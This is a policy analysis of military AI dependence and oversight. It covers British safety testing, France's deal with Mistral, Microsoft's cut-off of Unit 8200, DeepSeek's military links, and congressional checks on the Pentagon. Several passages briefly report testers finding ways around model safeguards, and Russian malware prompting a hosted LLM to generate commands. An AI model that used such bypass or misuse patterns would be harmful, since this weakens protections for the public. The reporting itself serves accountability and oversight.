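British defence buyers have historically lacked the expertise to judge whether a model is reliable and secure, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the American think tank CSIS. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of DSIT, has such expertise. Its staff of roughly 100 come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They usually get a model before its release, measure what it can do, try to get around its safeguards and report any problems to the developer, which then tries to fix them.

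AISI mostly studies general risks, such as whether a model will help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The army also needs to know whether a particular system works with its own radios, maps and procedures, which requires different tests. But AISI's staff could help design those tests, and in 2025 Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that the institute was working with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

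The institute has no legal right to see a model, but it had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the company switched them off in response to a US Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026. In a House of Lords debate four days after the letter, one member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch. The minister confirmed the tests but did not comment on the claim about the safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Both accounts can be right, since the institute may have found narrower bypasses.

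In September, AISI's access to new models came into doubt. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

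The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute therefore lets Britain form its own judgment of models, but Washington can interrupt the institute's access for testing as easily as it can interrupt the supply.

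### Leverage instead of self-sufficiency

The British government has decided not to build everything itself. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, argued in April that a country gains influence by making something others cannot do without. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) described a £500 million fund for British AI companies and £400 million that the Ministry of Defence had set aside for British innovation.

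Britain also saw an opportunity in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. After the company was designated a supply chain risk, DSIT officials drew up proposals for a bigger London office and a second stock market listing there, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. Shehadi (2026), in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, reported that by mid-April Anthropic had announced London office space for 800 people. An office brings Britain jobs and expertise but doesn't give it control, and a larger British staff would not have kept Mythos and Fable running there in June.

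Two contracts from 2 December 2026 deal with the dependence more directly. One pays the British company Arondite £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch from one supplier's model to another's without replacing the underlying systems. The other pays Doubleword £2 million to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on computers in Britain for government use. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* presents both as a gain in sovereignty. They are sensible purchases for a country that expects to lose access to a model occasionally, but they are small. Arondite's contract is worth about 1.3% of Palantir's.

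### France's agreement with Mistral

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In March 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement with AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. The ministry described the agreement as a step towards a strategic partnership. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition. It lets all the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and several public bodies attached to the ministry, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, use Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD oversees the arrangement, and the models run on French infrastructure, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

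A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show how much the forces use Mistral or what they pay. But the planned work goes well beyond chatbots. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists research on robotics, models that handle images as well as text, and embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps its models off such devices.

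The French forces run Mistral's models on French infrastructure, so a foreign company cannot switch them off. A foreign government would also find it hard to stop Mistral from supplying the next version, because Mistral is a French company. An American developer could supply models it cannot switch off, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but it could not promise that the US government would let it supply the next version.

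### Germany and Helsing

Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, is a defence company rather than a frontier developer. It writes software for weapons and sensors and builds the HX-2, a strike drone that can navigate and recognise targets when an enemy jams its radio link. In February 2025 the company said it would make 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine. The same week, it announced a partnership with Mistral on "vision-language-action" models, which use camera images and an instruction in words to produce a movement or other action. Mistral contributes its knowledge of large models and Helsing its knowledge of what drones and pilots need.

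Helsing is a weapons company, so it had no ban on weapons work to relax. It says it sells only to democracies and that a human makes the critical decisions. Such a company is unlikely to refuse on principle to build autonomous weapons for a government, but it also offers the government less of the outside caution that Anthropic offered the Pentagon.

Germany's preference for domestic suppliers has limits. In May 2025 BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computing, ordered a private Google cloud with no connection to outside networks. A year later the French defence company Thales agreed with Google to build a "sovereign" cloud in Germany, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

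### Did the American dispute strengthen the case for national models?

European politicians arguing for AI sovereignty mostly cited the June cut-off, not the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Days after the cut-off, France and Germany called for European sovereignty in AI at a Paris trade fair, as Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported. The German interior minister warned that countries without their own technology could end up "among the victims". ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse* also describes a research centre that the two countries plan to share. In July the European Commission acknowledged that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU and that opaque processes often decide who gets them, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook,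 2026).

Australia's experience should worry defence ministries most. Its security agencies were among the organisations that received a preview of Mythos about two weeks before the June order. When the United States lifted its controls less than three weeks after imposing them, the public regained access to Fable, but the Australian agencies did not regain access to Mythos at that point. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Australia is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so other allies probably can't count on better treatment.

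Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, wrote in a newspaper column that access came back but nobody in Europe had any say in the decision, according to IT Pro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. Mensch profits if Europeans agree with him, but he is right about who decided.

Businesses have mostly kept buying American AI because they find the products better and quicker to adopt. A bank that lost access could survive a few weeks with an older model. An army at war might not, so it has more reason to pay for a weaker model that it is sure to keep. The size of the gap matters a great deal for some tasks. A six-month lag is a nuisance in drafting reports, but in finding software flaws it could leave a network open to an enemy with the newer model.

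A national model also doesn't remove every foreign dependence, because Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls. For most middle-sized countries, the better lesson of 2026 is probably to keep a tested replacement ready, which costs much less than trying to match the American developers.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system collected calls from across Gaza and the West Bank, and people in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Leaked files showed about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said that intelligence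 from the calls had helped plan airstrikes and arrests.

Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company published a review that found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza, but the company acknowledged that it could not see everything customers did. After the August report it hired outside lawyers to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

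Microsoft did not listen to any of the recordings, because it had promised customers not to look at their content. Its investigators worked instead from the company's own contracts, bills and emails, which confirmed parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Bills can show how much data a customer stores, but not whether the data consists of a whole population's phone calls. Microsoft depended on the journalists and their sources for that, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself.

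The cut-off came fifty days after the August report. According to The Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the army's abilities had not suffered. Microsoft's other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft enforced its terms, but the surveillance continued, much as Project Maven continued after Google left. The case still shows that a supplier can cut off an important military customer and suffer little for it. Israel is a small part of Microsoft's market and could not threaten the company's sales elsewhere, whereas Hegseth could threaten Anthropic's.

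Israel had already protected itself against this risk in another contract, Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to its government. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the deal bars both companies from cutting off or restricting Israel's access, even if they decide that it has broken their terms of service. Hegseth later tried to do roughly the same thing with "any lawful use".

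### What is known about China's military and DeepSeek?

A 2017 Chinese law requires every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese developers have no independent courts in which to challenge the government as Anthropic did. The state rarely needs to compel companies openly, since a company that depends on official goodwill has good reason to cooperate before being ordered to.

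DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became the best-known Chinese developer in January 2025. That June, a US official told Reuters that the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related industry, and accused it of willingly helping the armed forces. Reuters could not verify the count. In October, Reuters published its own review of hundreds of papers, patents and tenders. Its reporters had seen about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The two counts may well be compatible, because the official's count included suppliers and a single project can produce many mentions.

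Some of the documents describe products. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That is exactly 3,600 times faster, which looks more like a promotional figure than a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

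The public records are good evidence of wide interest in DeepSeek across the Chinese military, but weak evidence of how the military uses it in the field. A tender proves that an office wanted something, not that the office received it or that soldiers use it. Researchers like to name a famous model in their titles, as arms makers do in their brochures. The most sensitive purchases never appear in public.

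They are also weak evidence of DeepSeek's role, because the company publishes its weights and a military institute can download a model and build on it without telling anyone. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, banned military use "in any way", but the company dropped the ban a month later when it released its R1 model under a standard open licence. Only evidence of direct help, such as engineers or custom versions, would support the American accusation, and the US government has not published any.

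### Models that need no supplier

Foreign armies can also use downloadable models without the developer's permission. In June 2024, researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. They built it by further training a version of Meta's Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta told Reuters that any such use was unauthorised, but it could not revoke access or trace the copies.

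A developer that runs its models on its own servers can do more to stop misuse, as two Russian cases show. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The group had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it attributed, with moderate confidence, to the same group. The malware sent prompts to a Qwen model through the American platform Hugging Face to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. Hugging Face can block such requests, but the hackers could then download Qwen and run it on their own computer.

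The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models from China match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, restrictions on closed models delay a determined military by about half a year in cyber operations, because it can use open-weight models instead.

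Open models attract friendly governments for the same reasons. A ministry can inspect the model, adapt it, train away unwanted refusals and keep it permanently. The Pentagon has signed deals with Nvidia and Reflection partly because of their work on open models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

### Who can refuse, compel and see?

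| Arrangement | Who can refuse to supply? | Who can compel the supplier? | Who can see the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with American models | The developer, or Washington through export controls | Washington, much more than London | The ministry, and whoever runs the servers |
| France, with Mistral | Mistral, at the risk of losing an important customer | The French state, which has emergency powers to requisition | The ministry |
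| Israel, with Microsoft | Microsoft, which did | Nobody in Israel | The unit; Microsoft saw bills and storage, but not content |
| China, with DeepSeek | Hardly anyone | The Chinese state | The military, and DeepSeek only if it helps |
| Any army, with a published model | Nobody | Nobody needs to | Only the army |

Governments that worry about losing access to AI models want to hold the weights, run them on their own computers and be able to change suppliers. Each of these steps also makes it harder for the developer to enforce limits on use. Microsoft could act against Unit 8200 only because the recordings were on its servers, and it learned what they were from a newspaper report. If the unit had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Microsoft would have had no bills to examine and no service to cut off.

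## Who checks how the military uses these systems?

Congress has the strongest powers over military AI, but it depends on the Pentagon and its contractors for information. The Pentagon's testers can examine the systems directly, but the administration has cut their central office and wants to cut it further. Journalists can sue for documents and developers can attach conditions to a sale, though neither sees much of what happens on a classified network. Courts can act only when someone sues, and the Government Accountability Office can only recommend changes.

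### What can Congress find out?

Any member of Congress can write to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon does not have to answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about military AI on 23 March 2026 and again on 6 July. In the second letter, she complained of the department's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers. She asked ten questions and set a deadline of 20 July. She asked why the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She also asked how the Pentagon checks targeting information that AI produces, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular use. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

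Hegseth had already made it harder for Congress to get informal answers. CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress* reported that an October 2025 memo requires nearly every Pentagon office, including the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders, to get approval before communicating with Congress. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, is exempt. Having a central office approve these communications can keep answers consistent, but it also means that an officer with doubts about a targeting tool cannot officially brief a committee without Hegseth's staff knowing.

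Legal duties to report are more dependable than letters. Congress puts them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three that concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements. Congress should therefore hear promptly about the rewrite that Trump ordered in June. But the briefings and notices come after the decision, and because all three duties concern autonomous weapons, they probably don't cover a language model that ranks targets for a person to approve, as Claude reportedly did in Maven.

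Congressional committees can compel answers, and Democrats will control them from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and notes that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance. A committee can issue a subpoena and, if someone ignores it, ask the full House or Senate to hold that person in contempt. In November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, dismissed Democrats' demands for documents because they did not yet run the committees.

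### The order on contractors' dealings with Congress

On 20 November, 17 days after the midterm elections, Trump signed Executive Order 14438. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) quotes its main provisions:

- Contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any "pending or future congressional request" concerning their communications or work with the executive branch.
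- They must "abide by any instructions" to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has decided are protected by executive privilege.
- The same duties apply to subcontractors, and prime contractors are responsible for seeing that they comply.
- Agencies must consider penalties for companies that disobey, including ending their contracts and barring them from new ones.

Executive privilege lets a president keep some deliberations confidential, but CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* calls it "far from absolute". Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House oversight committee, said the order makes contractors get permission before they comply with congressional oversight. The quoted provisions are somewhat narrower, since companies must report every request but have to withhold only communications that officials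 have declared privileged. The difference may be small in practice, because the order sets no deadline for deciding what is privileged, and a committee could wait months for an answer.

The White House argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they cannot rely on confidentiality, according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The concern is reasonable for classified AI work, where even a list of common prompts could reveal what a command is planning. But some congressional committees routinely handle classified information, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to withhold such information from them.

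Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) is more cautious. In the law firm's view, Congress can still subpoena documents that a company has been told to withhold, but its demand does not override a valid claim of privilege. A company could therefore be held in contempt for obeying the White House, or lose its contracts for obeying Congress.

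If a committee asked OpenAI for its final Pentagon contract and its emails with officials about refusal rates, OpenAI would have to report both requests. The White House would struggle to argue that the signed contract is a confidential deliberation, but it would have a stronger case for the emails. In August the Justice Department concluded that privilege can cover some communications with "private advisers". The 2025 agreements require developers to advise the Pentagon on adopting AI, so the White House might argue that they are such advisers. After what happened to Anthropic, most developers would take a threat to their contracts seriously.

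### The defence bill for 2027

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 is the best chance to put limits on military AI into law soon. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to start debate on its own, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. Democrats blocked the Senate debate over the total cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. As of 4 December, the final package was expected within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Until the negotiators release it, the two chambers' drafts are the best guide to what it may contain.

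The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft has the stricter rules. It would put the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add details that the directive lacks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists them. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

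The records could matter most, because every other check depends on evidence. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use them to see what the software had displayed and which data it had relied on, instead of having to reconstruct this from people's memories.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Democratic senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the draft defense bill would effectively override Trump's order to update the directive. The amendment would stop the Pentagon from abandoning human judgment altogether, but officials would still have a lot of freedom to decide how much is appropriate.

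The House draft also includes a system for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models faster. The advocacy group ARI criticised an earlier House text for doing nothing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. Both drafts are weak on surveillance. The Senate text's protections for Americans are less specific than those in separate bills from several Democrats, according to the Arms Control Association.

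### Who tests a model before soldiers use it?

Developers test their models before release, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test them again before approving them for a network. These tests may not show whether soldiers can do a particular job better with the model. Operational testing is meant to show this by having ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions, ideally against people who are trying to defeat it. The Pentagon has had a central office for operational testing since the 1980s, separate from the officials who buy the equipment.

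The Pentagon halved the staff of this office in 2025, and its budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate draft would add to the office's work by requiring it to make sure that autonomous and AI systems work against "adaptive adversaries". Another Senate provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Because the command's purpose would be to field these systems, it would have an interest in good test results, although users know best what they need. A strong central office would be the natural safeguard against that conflict of interest.

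The CDAO, which signed the 2025 agreements with developers, has told the public little about its testing. When a DefenseScoop reporter asked what the office had done to establish that the four companies' models could be trusted for military work, an official said it was using "risk management practices" and would assess risks during the prototype projects, but declined to say more (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

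Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called this a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, and he used to discuss testing publicly without revealing sensitive details. He thought the office could simply have said that it would work closely with the companies on testing. His complaint is about openness and does not show that the CDAO skipped any tests. Trying out a prototype is also a normal way to learn about its risks. But Shanahan added that the Pentagon needs real confidence in a model before using it in operations, and that this requires both the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests.

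Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' weights. Testers need the weights to study a model's inner workings; otherwise they can only send it prompts and judge the answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. Presumably its cloud partners hold them for the military, and Pentagon staff can use the model but not examine how it works inside.

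In its act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and to apply it to all major systems by January 2028. Hegseth wants new models to reach users within 30 days of release, so the military could replace a model several times before the first assessments are due. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer. For example, a targeting tool with 200 users might not need an assessment, even though a chatbot that fills in travel forms for thousands of people would.

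A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, has a much clearer standard: AI used to apply force may not make more errors than trained human operators. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, so it would easily have failed to meet this standard. But a system could pass such a test in an empty desert and still be dangerous in a town, so the test conditions matter as much as the threshold. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, another Democrat, would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present.

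### What can the public learn?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. It does not apply to companies, and agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets. The Intercept, with a lawyer's help, used the Act to obtain contract papers that Senator Warren had demanded from Hegseth by letter with less success. But the papers came out more than a year after the first agreements, with large parts blacked out, and the Pentagon disowned one of them without supplying the correct version. Even a complete contract would show only what the military may do with a model, and records of what it actually does are mostly classified.

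The government discloses some information because it helps its case in court. In June 2026 the head of the CDAO made a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security, the declaration said that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war, and that these workflows had helped to strike "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". This is among the clearest official statements that a frontier model was used in attacks, although it doesn't explain what Grok did or how accurate it was. A few weeks later Warren was still asking Hegseth whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets at any stage.

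Reporters also now have less access. In October 2025 nearly every major news organisation gave up its workspace in the Pentagon rather than accept new rules on publishing information, even some unclassified information, without approval. Journalists now depend more on leaks, the source of most of what the public knows about Minab.

### Can developers act as overseers?

A developer is a weak overseer once its model runs on a classified network, because the developer usually cannot see the prompts and risks losing a customer if it complains.

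OpenAI says it will have cleared staff on site, who may notice misuse and could later tell an investigator what happened. But their main job is to make the system work for the customer, so they are not independent inspectors. They would be more useful if the contract let them report directly to the Pentagon's inspector general.

The November order makes their position more awkward. Existing law protects people from reprisals for disclosing misconduct to Congress, and the order does not address those protections. Tillipman points out that they do not protect a company from losing its contracts for answering a congressional request. An engineer who reports a problem might therefore be legally protected when the employer is not. Schiff's bill would add whistleblower protections, according to Gizmodo.

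### Should Congress set the limits?

People who want Congress to set the limits argue that a law binds every supplier and administration, while a contract binds only the company that signed it and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for such limits in the 2027 act. Supporters do not necessarily want less military AI. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of her bill, begins by urging the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale".

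The Pentagon holds that contracts should allow any lawful use, and Trump has ordered it to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. The law of war already applies to every attack, regardless of the software used to plan it, and military lawyers advise commanders on what it permits. New rules could also do harm. A law requiring a person to approve every shot might prevent a ship from stopping a volley of missiles in time. Even Basumallik and colleagues, who favour closer oversight, accept that technical standards in a statute can quickly become outdated and be hard to change.

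These arguments are fairly strong for weapons, where the law already forbids the worst outcomes and the main gaps are in testing and evidence. Keeping records and reporting failures would partly fill those gaps without slowing soldiers in combat. The arguments are much weaker for surveillance. If agencies may legally buy Americans' location data and analyse it with AI, a careful military lawyer will approve the purchase, and only Congress or the courts can change that.

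Support in Congress follows a different pattern:

| Proposal | Who supports it? | Is it in the 2027 drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports of AI failures | Both parties | House and Senate |
| Keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Both parties | Senate |
| Put human judgment over weapons into law | Democrats wrote it, and Republicans on the Senate committee accepted it | Senate |
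| Study how AI affects operators' skills | Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton | A separate bill |
| Require AI to make no more errors than trained people | Slotkin | A separate bill |
| Set specific limits on domestic surveillance | Mainly Democrats | Mostly separate bills |

There is clearer evidence that developers support certain ideas for laws than that they support particular bills. Amodei has asked for laws on domestic autonomous weapons and purchased data, which puts Anthropic closest to the Democrats' separate bills. OpenAI has not made clear which military uses it wants the law to restrict.

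The new majorities will be too small to pass the stricter proposals. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, but ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Limits on surveillance will therefore need Republican votes, or will have to be part of a bill that Trump wants to sign.
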